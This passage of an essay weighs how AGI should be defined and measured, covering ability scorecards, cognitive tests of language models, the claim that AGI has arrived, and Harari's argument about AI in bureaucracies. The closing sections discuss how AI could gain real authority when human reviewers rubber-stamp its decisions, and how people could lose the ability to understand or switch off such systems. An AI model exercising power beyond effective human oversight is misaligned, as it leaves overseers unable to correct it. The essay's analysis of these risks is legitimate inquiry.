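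Fourati thinks even 24% is too high, because the score for each ability is itself an average. GPT-5 got 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, but a geometric mean of its five parts gives 5%. Nearly all of that drop comes from a card-sorting test worth a single point, which GPT-5 failed. He also notes that GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were 10% to 18%, are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, since ARC-AGI-2 tests mainly one ability. Later models scored above 90% on it, but those scores don't measure their long-term memory.

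No single exponent is right for every purpose. Good hearing can't replace memory in an assistant who has to follow a case for months, but a translator of letters may need no hearing at all.

### A general factor and simple failures

Strict rules make the most sense if abilities depend on one another, as they seem to in people. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) looked for a similar connection in language models by applying factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, including science questions, programming and tool use. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

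A general factor is compatible with uneven profiles, because it describes how models differ from one another, not how a single model's abilities compare. If three models scored 90%, 60% and 30% in mathematics, and 30%, 20% and 10% on picture puzzles, the two sets of scores would be perfectly correlated, and one factor would explain all the variation between models. Yet every model would score three times as high in mathematics as on picture puzzles. The factor may simply reflect computing power, since earlier research that Hendrycks and colleagues cite found that many capabilities rise with the amount used in pre-training.

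Haznitrama and colleagues then gave ten models from 2025 three tests that psychologists use with people. In Raven's matrices, the model has to find the missing piece of a 3-by-3 pattern. In the box test, it has to search for hidden tokens without reopening boxes it has already ruled out. In the Wisconsin card test, it is told whether each match is "right" or "wrong" and has to work out whether to match cards by colour, shape or number. It also has to notice when the rule changes without warning. The table gives some of the results, with those for the box and card tests taken from the harder versions.

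| | Matrices, text | Matrices, images | Boxes, text | Boxes, images | Cards, text | Cards, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 28% | 100% | 63% | 82% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59% | 40% | 100% | 79% | 78% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 21% | 87% | 1% | 77% | 71% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49% | 49% | 76% | 14% | 23% | 7% |
| People | no score | 81% | 100% | 100% | 56% | 56% |

Only the human score for the matrices comes from testing people. The other human scores are calculations of how well a careful person would do with a full record of past moves and, on the card test, the worst possible luck.

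The models' trouble with the boxes often came from misreading the picture. In an average run with images, Claude chose nonexistent boxes 47 times. A model that can't tell which boxes are there will fail a memory test even if its memory is good. The models could also do only a limited amount of reasoning on each turn of the box and card tests, and newer models may do better.

The card results cast doubt on the scorecard's precision. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for this ability, but here it beat the human reference score in both text and images, making roughly one wrong guess for each new rule. The two teams used different versions of the test and different pass marks. If changing the version can turn a fail into a pass, the scorecard is too sensitive, because failing that one item cuts GPT-5's reasoning score from 70% to 5%.

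### Whether a human list suits machines

When a psychologist tests someone's memory with a few lists of words, the result predicts how well the person will remember other things. Melanie Mitchell argues in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) that such predictions often fail for AI. A system may do very well on one problem and fail on another that looks almost the same to a person.

One of her examples is a school problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The answer is 190. Researchers at Apple added that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average, which doesn't change the answer, and found that models did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this. The finding is from 2025 and may not hold for the latest models, but it shows why passing a test can be weaker evidence of ability for a model than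 for a person.

Mitchell also points out that tests for people rely on assumptions nobody needs to state, such as that the test-taker hasn't memorised much of the internet. A student who gets top marks in a physics exam probably understands physics, but a model with the same marks may have trained on thousands of similar questions. Hendrycks and colleagues partly allow for this by requiring checks for memorisation and recommending reworded questions.

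A deeper problem is that factor analysis can only find abilities on which people differ. If nearly everyone can do something, the scores hardly vary, and the ability may never appear on the list. A machine could lack it and still get full marks. The forum post *a bad definition of agi* gives the example of a hairdresser who cuts your hair exactly as you asked, then tells you it looks awful. The writer thinks models lack something that most people have and the scorecard misses, but can't say exactly what.

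The scorecard also departs from the human model in places. Its visual processing tasks include making a short video of a grizzly bear catching a fish, which no adult can do without equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this difference and count the task as a stand-in for imagination.

Aguilera Briones separates the theory, which psychologists developed without AI in mind, from the choices that Hendrycks and colleagues made when adapting the tests and setting the weights. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same theory but gives half the total to sensory and motor ability, so a system with no body and perfect scores on everything else would get 50%.

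### Workarounds and abilities

Developers often use a model's strengths to cover its weaknesses, and Hendrycks and colleagues call the results "capability contortions". Their two main examples are long contexts and retrieval-augmented generation. With a long context, the model receives a huge amount of text at once, such as all the code for a program, instead of having to remember it. With retrieval-augmented generation, software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, so the model relies less on facts it may misremember.

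Hendrycks and colleagues argue that neither rereading past records nor searching them is a substitute for memory. Rereading everything takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and stops working when a task depends on weeks of experience. If an assistant's work adds 10,000 tokens to its records each day, it will have 2.5 million to reread after 250 working days. Search avoids this, but it mainly looks up facts and doesn't build up experience as a person does. They suggest that a real solution might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it works.

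The opposing view is that only the result matters. This is roughly the standard in OpenAI's Charter, which is based on whether a system outperforms people at work, not how. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a cruder version, in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They reply that the iPhone has made billions without being intelligent. This is a good reason not to define intelligence by profit, but it doesn't show that workarounds are inadequate for a particular job. For example, a customer who receives a correct invoice has no reason to care whether the clerk remembered the payment terms or looked them up.

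Under the scorecard, a model may not use search to answer most factual questions, but it may for questions about current affairs, such as who is president. This exception is reasonable because people also need to look up the news. But people also keep diaries and address books, so the same reasoning could justify letting a model use external records as memory.

Mitchell describes a network that learned to identify cancerous skin lesions with high accuracy, partly by checking whether the photograph contained a ruler. Doctors had often measured the malignant lesions, so rulers were a useful clue in the test images. The clue would disappear in a clinic that never used rulers. Anyone who judges a system only by its results therefore needs results from conditions like those it will face in use, including unusual ones.

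The evidence on workarounds for memory is mixed. On every turn, Haznitrama and colleagues gave models an accurate record of their previous moves. This raised GLM 4.6V's score on the hard card test with images from 6% to 41%, but the average improvement across models was not statistically significant, and several models did slightly worse on the boxes. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when the harness preserved more of its reasoning. Notes seem to help only models that can already use them well.

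Researchers could test how far notes can replace memory by running the scorecard's memory items twice, with notes and without. A system with a file of notes would probably recall a phone number after two days, as a person with an address book would. A better test would come after several months of work, when the file is long, some entries contradict others, and the system has to recognise which old case resembles the new one before it can search for that case.

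## The claim that general intelligence has already arrived

In late 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 less than 60% on their scorecard and treated AGI as something developers had yet to build. A few months later, four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in the journal Nature that AGI already existed (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). They argued that language models can be generally intelligent despite their weaknesses, because people have weaknesses too and we still call them generally intelligent.

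### The argument from fair comparison

Chen and colleagues begin with an informal definition, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*: "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They then refine it to require enough breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and enough depth (strong performance within each). They admit that any exact threshold for "enough" would be arbitrary, so they rely on clear cases. A human has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't, however well it calculates.

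Erika Johnson, who describes the argument for the authors' university, lists four things they think general intelligence does not require:

- Perfection, since experts make mistakes even in their own fields
- Universality, since nobody can do every cognitive task
- Human likeness, since the human brain is only one possible design
- Superintelligence, since people don't have it

The evidence comes in three tiers of increasing difficulty. The lowest, the level of the Turing test (in which a machine tries to pass as human in a text conversation), requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think the leading models have met the lower two, and that the top one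 can't be necessary for general intelligence because very few people meet it.

For the lowest tier, Johnson cites a San Diego experiment from March 2025 in which judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the real people. For the middle tier, the argument is that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. A person doesn't have to win an olympiad medal to count as generally intelligent, and we don't look inside people's heads to check that they understand. The models pass if the same standard applies to them.

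This is a good argument against a critic who demands perfection. It's weaker on breadth, because the informal and refined definitions set different standards. A system that was strong in mathematics, language and science would have considerable breadth, but it could still fail at many other things people do and so fall short of "almost all" cognitive tasks.

The comment also answers objections one at a time, arguing that general intelligence doesn't require a body, fast learning or goals of one's own. Each exemption may be reasonable, but a system that needed all of them might fall short of doing almost everything a person can. Daniel Story, a commenter at Daily Nous, makes the related complaint that the piece calls it anthropocentric bias to demand some human abilities, although its own starting definition refers to what humans can do.

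### World models and words

Critics such as Yann LeCun say that language models lack a working model of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. By that definition, a language model that can explain what would happen to a glass dropped on a carpet rather than a stone floor would have a world model that covers at least glasses and floors.

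Other researchers use the term differently, so both sides can be right. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) requires only that some simple function can read the current state of the world from the network's activations, as a linear probe read the Othello board. Unlike LeCun's definition, it doesn't require the network to predict the results of actions. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell describes people's models of the world as doing much more, letting a driver make sense of an unfamiliar street scene, guess why the people in it are behaving as they are, predict what comes next, plan a response and imagine how things could have been different.

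In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) connect behaviour with the stronger definition by proving that any agent that can generalise to goals requiring several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They also show that an observer can extract this model from the agent's choices. The better the agent performs, or the more complex the goals it can reach, the more accurate its model must be. So if a language model generalises in this way, it has a predictive model of its environment, but the proof doesn't establish that any particular language model generalises this well.

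A model's ability to answer questions about changed circumstances is also a matter of degree. The taxi network almost always gave valid routes through Manhattan until a detour put it somewhere unexpected. A few correct answers about glasses and floors therefore show that a model can predict some things about the world, but not that it can do so as widely or consistently as a person.

A second objection is that the models know only words. Chen and colleagues answer that language is "humanity's most powerful tool for compressing and capturing knowledge about reality". Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, replies that compressed knowledge needs a reader who can unpack it, and that a person can give a plausible briefing on astrophysics without having mastered the subject.

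Research on blind people partly supports Chen and colleagues, since it shows that people can learn a good deal about appearances without sight. But people's writing also leaves out things that have nothing to do with sight. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) says that law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He says this is because the models have read the courts' written decisions, while judges are often moved by considerations they don't write down. If he is right, the missing information would have to come from watching judges work, or from a record of which arguments succeeded with which judge, and adding photographs to the training data won't supply it.

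### Stephen Hawking and the missing body

Chen and colleagues use the physicist Stephen Hawking, their best-known example, to answer the objection that intelligence requires a body. Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, they write, and his physical limitations didn't diminish his intelligence. They also imagine an alien who talks to us by radio and a brain kept alive in a vat, both of which people would call intelligent.

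Hawking's life supports a narrower conclusion. According to The Hustle's *The tech that allowed Stephen Hawking to communicate his ideas*, doctors diagnosed his motor neuron disease in 1963, when he was 21. His speech deteriorated in the late 1970s and was gone by 1985, when he was in his early forties. He walked, handled objects and talked as a child, and he learned physics before he lost these abilities.

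Even in later life, Stephen Hawking had lost far more of his ability to move and speak than of his ability to perceive. Scientific American's *Intel Upgrades Stephen Hawking's Portal to the World* describes how he wrote. A cursor moved continuously over text on a screen, and he chose each character by watching the cursor and twitching a cheek muscle to stop it, which he could not have done without sight.

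| | Learned from | Receives now | Responds through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking in later life | All the senses, movement and conversation | Sight, sound and touch | Text, a character at a time |
| Adult blind from birth | Everything except sight | Everything except sight | Speech and movement |
| Text-only model | Text | Text | Text |
| Multimodal model | Text and images, sometimes sound or video | Text and images, sometimes sound or video | Mostly text |

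Hawking's case shows that a person can exercise great intelligence with almost no speech or movement, but not that anyone could acquire it without a life of perception. The alien example has the same problem, since we would naturally imagine the alien growing up on a planet of its own. The brain in the vat may have come from someone who once had a body.

Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, thinks the Hawking example also misses why people say general intelligence requires a body. They think a system must receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, not that bodies are special in themselves. Hawking received feedback and adapted to it when he had conversations, read replies and changed his mind. A language model that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again also gets feedback, although from a much narrower environment.

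Human learning also depends on older and messier bodily systems, which affect what people want and pay attention to. A contributor to the Leiter Reports discussion doubts that prediction and rewards can replace all of them.

Nobody could settle this by finding a better example than Hawking. If a system needs perception to acquire some ability, a model trained without perception will lack it, and a test can reveal the gap. If the model passes a fair test, it has acquired the ability some other way. A system's history is a reason to look for particular weaknesses, and tests with picture puzzles and game worlds have revealed some, but that history can't by itself show that an ability is absent.

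### Goals and speed of learning

Chen and colleagues concede that current models don't form independent goals. Even an agent that writes and repairs software usually starts only when a user gives it a task. They compare such a system to the Oracle of Delphi, which they describe as giving accurate answers when people consult it and otherwise doing nothing. They think such an oracle would be intelligent, and conclude that intelligence doesn't require autonomy.

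This may be true of intelligence, but OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous". An oracle couldn't meet that definition, however good its answers were. The philosophy blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) points out that the comment moves from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence" as if they were the same thing. Many people distinguish the two, because AGI has come to include requirements about work, autonomy or both.

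The comment's reply about learning has a similar difficulty. Models need vastly more data than children do, but Chen and colleagues say that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who took a single year. François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, so by his definition the faster learner would be more intelligent. More chess results can't settle which view is right. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 might have met both standards, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much practice it had on similar tasks.

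### Do the models have enough breadth?

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus replied to the comment in Nature and then published a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. Success on benchmarks doesn't establish that competence. A benchmark isolates one skill under controlled conditions, and developers now often train on the benchmark or on artificial data that closely resembles it. A model can therefore do well on the test and badly in a real setting that differs only slightly.

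*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) takes a similar view. It accepts that benchmark scores have risen as models have grown, but argues that this doesn't show that models meet the structural requirements of general intelligence, because the available benchmarks don't cover all of those requirements.

Some of these factual claims have held up better than others. Marcus and his co-authors say that models struggle with long tasks, but METR has since measured one that completes tasks of at least 16 hours half the time. They also cite an estimate that AI would raise total productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and evidence that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns. That is weak evidence about intelligence, because useful technologies often take years to change how firms work, and a country full of intelligent people could still have a stagnant economy. Their point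 about small changes in a task is stronger, since models did worse when researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school problems, and have had trouble with unfamiliar clock faces.

They also describe an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The models often gave the same final ratings as people but reached them differently. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or decline to judge, while the models tended to answer confidently.

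Marcus and his co-authors draw the sweeping conclusion from cases like this that similar behaviour by itself gives no insight into the processes behind it. But the researchers found the difference by looking at more behaviour, varying the evidence and observing how confidence changed. The experiment is a good reason to distrust agreement on one narrow measure, but it also shows that better-designed tests can tell different processes apart.

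### Is behaviour evidence at all?

Better test results would not persuade other critics. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) says that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes and compare their outputs. He thinks only the human mind is a black box. Scientists don't yet fully understand how it produces behaviour, and the concept of intelligence comes from the human case. Engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting tokens. He argues that this mechanism already explains what the models do, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation.

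The Othello experiment shows why this explanation may be incomplete. The researchers fully knew the network's design and training, and that it predicted the next move. They still had to run experiments to discover that it kept a representation of the board and used it to choose moves. "It predicts tokens" and "it tracks the board" were both true, at different levels of detail. Similarly, a language model could both predict tokens and reason.

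Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle, but that showing that it has been achieved would take behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. It is hard to see how any computer program could meet this standard, since its operations always account for its output, even if nobody can follow them all. The standard would also be hard to apply to people. If neuroscientists one day explained every step by which a brain proves a theorem, few of us would conclude that mathematicians had never been intelligent.

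Salvaggio associates the Nature comment with functionalism, which he describes as the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. Developers train language models to produce text that looks like the work of a thoughtful person. Salvaggio objects that it is circular to build a system to show signs of thought and then use those signs as proof that it thinks.

This is a serious problem for the Turing test. If developers reward a model for sounding human, a judge who takes it for human has learned mainly that the training worked. The objection does much less damage to the middle tier of evidence. Salvaggio accepts that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can. A correct proof also stays correct whether or not its author was trying to impress anyone. His contrasting examples are tasks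 in which the words are supposed to convey an experience, such as consoling a lonely person or writing about police brutality.

The philosopher Edward Feser goes further in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. He defines intelligence as forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. He compares AI to stage magic, which we know isn't real however convincing it becomes, because the magician's methods can only produce an imitation. He thinks computers can likewise only imitate intelligence, because they respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. But the comparison is only convincing to someone who already agrees that a system that manipulates symbols can't come to grasp their meaning, which is the point in dispute.

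Tim Maudlin, also a philosopher, offers a cleaner argument in the Daily Nous discussion. In principle, a program could hold a perfect conversation by looking up a stored reply to every possible message, without any intelligence of its own. So intelligence can't simply be producing the right outputs.

The table would be too large to build. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^100, or 10^500, possible messages of 100 tokens, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin knows this, and says it is irrelevant to a point about concepts. He is right that the example refutes a definition of intelligence as behaviour. But the size is relevant to a real system, because it means the system cannot have a stored reply for every possible message, so a model that answers new questions must be computing its answers in some way.

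Maudlin still counts behaviour as evidence, but he thinks people should weigh it together with everything else they know about how a system came to exist. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more closely in a shop where people have worked hard to make convincing fakes. This rule is reasonable, and Chen and colleagues could accept it without giving up their conclusion, as long as closer inspection keeps revealing real abilities.

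| | Do the models have enough breadth? | Can behaviour show intelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes, as it does for people |
| Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus | No | Not without evidence about the process |
| Vannacci | Not his objection | Not if a known mechanism explains it |
| Salvaggio | Not his main objection | Not if developers trained the system to imitate the signs |
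| Feser | Not his objection | No |
| Maudlin | Not his objection | Not by itself |

Only the first of these replies could weaken as models improve. Someone who agrees with Feser could watch a model do every job in the economy and still deny that it was intelligent. That position would be consistent, but it would give no reason to expect the model to fail at any of those jobs.

### Perhaps people aren't general either

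Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence. They set aside the view that nothing does, not even people, as coherent but too far removed from most discussion of AI. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting at Daily Nous, thinks this assumption is the important step. Alan Turing had a precise idea of a universal computer, which can carry out any computation that another computer can, but it isn't clear that he thought intelligence could be universal in the same way.

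LeCun is the best-known researcher who regards human intelligence as specialised, and a 2026 paper he co-wrote favours specialised systems that can adapt over the pursuit of generality. A little counting shows why universality is out of reach. Consider every possible rule that takes n yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer. There are 2^n combinations of inputs, and each rule can answer yes or no to each of them:

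number of rules = 2^(2^n)

With three inputs there are 256 rules. With 20 inputs, the number of rules has more than 315,000 digits. No brain or computer of any realistic size could represent more than a tiny fraction of them. People are good at the rules that matter in their lives, such as whether a shape is closed or a face is angry, and very bad at nearly all the others. They rarely notice this because a pattern that nobody can perceive looks like noise.

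But intelligence can be general without being universal. People play chess, farm rice and write tax law, and a person who can do one can usually learn something of the others. Chen and colleagues agree that people aren't universal, and Johnson reports their example of an octopus, which can control eight arms independently. They and LeCun largely agree on what people can and can't do, but they conclude that generality can't require universality, whereas LeCun would give up the word "general". Chen's own claim, in Johnson's account, is conditional: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

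On the specialised view, human abilities are one set among many possible sets, so researchers have no reason to expect a machine to acquire the same set, or to pass through "human level" at any single moment. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes the usual view, which places minds on a scale from narrow AI, through human-level AGI, to something greater. A system that can prove theorems but can't follow a tangled line has no obvious place on that scale.

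Psychologists use "general intelligence" more narrowly, to mean the common factor behind people's scores on different tests. This definition is compatible with a very uneven profile of scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have argued about the term largely without reference to the research on human intelligence tests.

### The "AGI era"

The dispute became commercial when OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Greg Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He was more careful about Astra itself, saying that people might look back and decide that AGI arrived around this time, and "I think it might be about this model". He left users to judge whether Astra met the definition.

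Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote a few days later that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). OpenAI had announced AGI's arrival even though its own chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI poorly defined and an "irrelevant marketing term".

Marcus objected that Huang had given no evidence and no definition, and called the claim an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". According to Business Today (2026), Marcus proposed a ten-point definition and judged that Astra met only one or two of the points. Their disagreement over whether AGI has arrived is too wide to come only from different readings of the same test scores, so they must have been using different standards, though Huang hadn't stated his.

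Marcus's approach has the advantage that other people can check it. Someone who disagrees can argue that Astra meets a third point, or that one of the ten doesn't belong in a definition of AGI. But his ten requirements have the same difficulty as the ten-ability scorecard, because he has to decide what to include and how many points are enough.

Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that researchers would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, given that Astra solved only about half of the puzzles in DominoBench. Chen and colleagues could accept every such failure and still call Astra generally intelligent, because they don't think general intelligence requires universality.

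Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, rejected the claim for another reason. She doesn't think any definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra by. What counts as "economically valuable work" under OpenAI's Charter, for example, depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward.

Some of these disagreements would survive even if everyone had complete information about what Astra can do:

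| Point in dispute | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Whether Astra fails at things a child can do | Testing |
| Whether such failures rule out AGI | Choosing a definition |
| Whether models stay reliable when a task changes slightly | Testing |
| Whether AGI must set its own goals | Choosing a definition |
| Whether needing more practice than a person counts against a system | Choosing a definition |
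| How much practice a model had on similar tasks | Disclosure by the developer |
| Whether correct behaviour can ever show understanding | Philosophical argument, if anything |

The choice of definition can have practical consequences. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement in October 2025, tying some of Microsoft's rights to when OpenAI says it has reached AGI. That version required an independent panel of experts to verify the claim. The panel would need to choose a definition to answer yes or no, whereas Brockman could leave that choice to his users.

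## Yuval Noah Harari's argument about AI bureaucrats

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks that AI could come to control much of human life without being generally intelligent. In his Financial Times essay *Beware the AI bureaucrats* (Harari, 2024), he imagines a corporate lawyer in the savannah. Her knowledge of contracts is no use against a lion, but inside a legal system she is far more powerful than all the world's lions, whose survival now depends on lawyers moving documents.

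Harari traces this kind of power to the invention of writing. Before written records, a family owned a field if the neighbours agreed that it did. The neighbours might let the family farm the field but not sell it to a foreigner. Kings struggled to collect taxes because nobody could remember who owned which field in hundreds of villages. Once officials in Mesopotamia began keeping records on clay tablets, owning a field came to mean having a tablet that recorded the ownership. A person with the right tablet could win in court even if the neighbours had picked fruit there for years. Officials could now direct land, taxes and soldiers by changing documents.

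The argument has four steps:

1. Much of the power in modern societies works through documents and rules.
2. Someone who masters a narrow field of documents and rules can have great power there, even if they would be helpless elsewhere.
3. AI can master such fields without general intelligence.
4. Therefore AI can gain great power without general intelligence.

In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* (2024), Harari told the magazine Noema that ChatGPT couldn't build an army in the savannah but would have "immense power" in the banking system.

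In his 2026 Tanner Lecture at Oxford, Harari said that AI lives in bureaucracies as fish live in the ocean, according to *Wenn Maschinen die Bürokratie erben* (Stino, 2026). Banks, courts and churches create trust between strangers, and they run on words that until now only humans could read. The description of Video Highlight's *AI has hacked the code of human civilization* calls AIs "native bureaucrats" because they can remember every law and transaction. But memory can't be the main reason for their power, because banks have stored transactions in databases for decades without losing control to them. The newer ability is to read a customer's letter about a missed payment and decide what to do about it.

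Harari also answered the objection that AI is powerful only in artificial environments such as chess. *'మనిషి గుట్టును' ఏఐ పట్టేసింది!*, a condensed Telugu version of the lecture, recounts his reply that every intelligence depends on its environment and that a human left alone on Mars would die within moments. He is right that an ability can matter a great deal even if it works in only one environment. But bureaucracy, unlike the Martian atmosphere, is an environment that people built and whose rules they can change.

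### Deciding a rent grant

Suppose a city gives emergency grants to tenants behind on rent. Applicants must have lived there for a year, and their income over the past three months must average no more than £1,800. One applicant received £1,500, £1,500 and £2,700, an average of £1,900, so the applicant does not qualify.

The decision requires three things:

- **Reading:** the application, the tenancy agreement, the bank statements and the landlord's letter
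- **Applying rules:** checking the dates, calculating the average and comparing it with the limit
- **Recording:** entering the decision and the reasons, writing to the tenant and, if the answer is yes, ordering the payment

Deciding whether a tenant gets a grant doesn't require movement or physical skill. It requires sight only if some of the documents are scans or photographs, and then only to read them. Yet the decision has physical consequences, because a tenant who doesn't get the grant may lose their home.

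Suppose that £900 of the third month's money came from the applicant's sister, to help pay for their mother's funeral. Without that £900, the average is £1,600 and the applicant qualifies. The rules still count it, because they treat all money received as income and the people who wrote them did not consider funerals.

### Is a lawyer really so narrow?

Harari describes the best lawyer in the United States as "an idiot savant" who may know corporate tax law but can't bake a cookie. But most lawyers could learn to bake one in an afternoon. Someone who knew only tax law would be a bad tax lawyer, because good lawyers also rely on ordinary human understanding. They know that clients sometimes lie about money, and that a grieving person may not read a letter carefully. To decide the rent case sensibly, an official also has to know what a funeral is and why a sister would help pay for one.

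A defender of Harari can reply that language models learn much of this from text, just as they learn the colours of animals they have never seen. This is a good reply, but it changes the argument, because a system that knows something about almost everything people write about, and is weak mainly in physical and visual tasks, is no longer an idiot savant. The argument then supports the claim that AI can have power without matching people in every domain, but not the claim that narrow expertise is enough to have it.

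Harari's best example of a narrow system with great influence is the social media algorithm. Companies gave these algorithms the single goal of increasing the time people spent on their platforms, and the algorithms learned to promote posts that provoked hate, fear and greed. They took over much of the work of newspaper editors, a job Lenin and Mussolini had used to gain influence. Researchers disagree about how much political damage the algorithms caused, but they certainly affect what billions of people see, and they have nothing like general intelligence. They can be so narrow because the companies reduced the task to one number, time spent, which an algorithm can increase without knowing what a conspiracy theory is. Nobody has a similar number for how fair a rent decision is.

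### When the rules run out

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied public employees who deal directly with people, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers. He argued that their decisions effectively become the policy, because they have to use their own judgement when the rules are unclear or don't fit the case. In the rent case, an official might decide that money for a funeral doesn't count as income, or ask the sister to confirm what it was for.

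Software may handle such cases worse. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi discuss the problem in *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They cite Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who argue that human officials use an unusual case to refine their understanding of a policy, while an algorithm just applies the categories it learned in training, sometimes with great confidence. Farrell and Shalizi think language models share this weakness because developers train them to perform well on average, at the expense of rare cases.

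Unlike a simple classifier, a language model can read the tenant's explanation and consider what the rule is for. The city could also tell it to pass unusual cases to a person, though this works only if the model recognises them. But human discretion has its own problems, and Lipsky described overworked officials who coped by sorting people into crude categories.

Even a model that used discretion badly would have power over the tenant, since a foolish refusal has the same effect as a sensible one. Poor judgement is a reason not to let AI make these decisions, but it would limit AI's power only if institutions noticed the mistakes and stopped using the system.

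### Who gives AI its authority

Officials and AI systems have power because an institution accepts their decisions, so competence alone isn't enough. Someone who has memorised every law still can't represent a client in court without a licence. Similarly, a model could judge the rent case perfectly, but nothing would happen until the city agreed to act on its answers.

Institutions can also give authority to a system that isn't competent. Farrell and Shalizi write that one of them asked someone close to DOGE, the cost-cutting project that Elon Musk led in the US government, whether firing large numbers of experts would harm national security. The person replied that it wouldn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026. If officials act on a belief like that, AI can have large effects before it has the abilities they expect.

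Harari thinks institutions will hand over authority to AI because it will understand the economy in more detail than any person, which will increase the pressure to trust it (interview in Hindustan Times, *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI*). Institutions may do this without openly saying so. Suppose a city requires an official to approve every recommendation an AI model makes, and she receives 200 a day. If she works seven and a half hours, she has two minutes and 15 seconds for each, too little time to check three bank statements. The model then makes most of the decisions, even though the official still has formal authority.

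Harari told Noema that people disagreed about how carefully Israel checked the targets that AI chose in Gaza. Some said that soldiers bombed them with very little checking, while others said that analysts reviewed each one thoroughly. He wasn't sure whom to believe, and suspected that practice had varied during the war.

An institution can take back the authority it has given an AI, but Harari doubts this would work on a large scale. People could switch off one faulty system, he says, but not all the world's armies, hospitals and schools. They wouldn't have to switch everything off at once, however. The city could have people decide rent grants again if it still employed some who knew how.

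That would be harder if nobody understood the system any more, which Harari now describes as his biggest fear. In Business Today's *Sapiens author warns*, he compares people in the future to cows, which can recognise humans but can't understand the markets where humans trade them. In the Tanner Lecture, he pointed to the financial crisis of 2007–08, when debt products had become too complex for most regulators to control. People designed those products, so dangerous complexity doesn't require AI. But people could investigate the crisis and rewrite the regulations afterwards, which would be much harder if only an AI understood what had gone wrong.

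### AI as a social technology

Harari argues that AI is an agent, not a tool, because it can make decisions and invent things its creators didn't foresee. Farrell and Shalizi see AI as a social technology, a means of organising relations among people, like a market or a bureaucracy, and think it is a mistake to treat large models as agents in the making. On this view, someone who asks a language model for advice is indirectly consulting the people who wrote its training text.

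These technologies make large societies manageable by leaving out most of the detail. In 19th-century Chicago, for example, merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The system helped trade, but it also let the owners of grain elevators mix good grain with worse grain until the mixture barely qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how.

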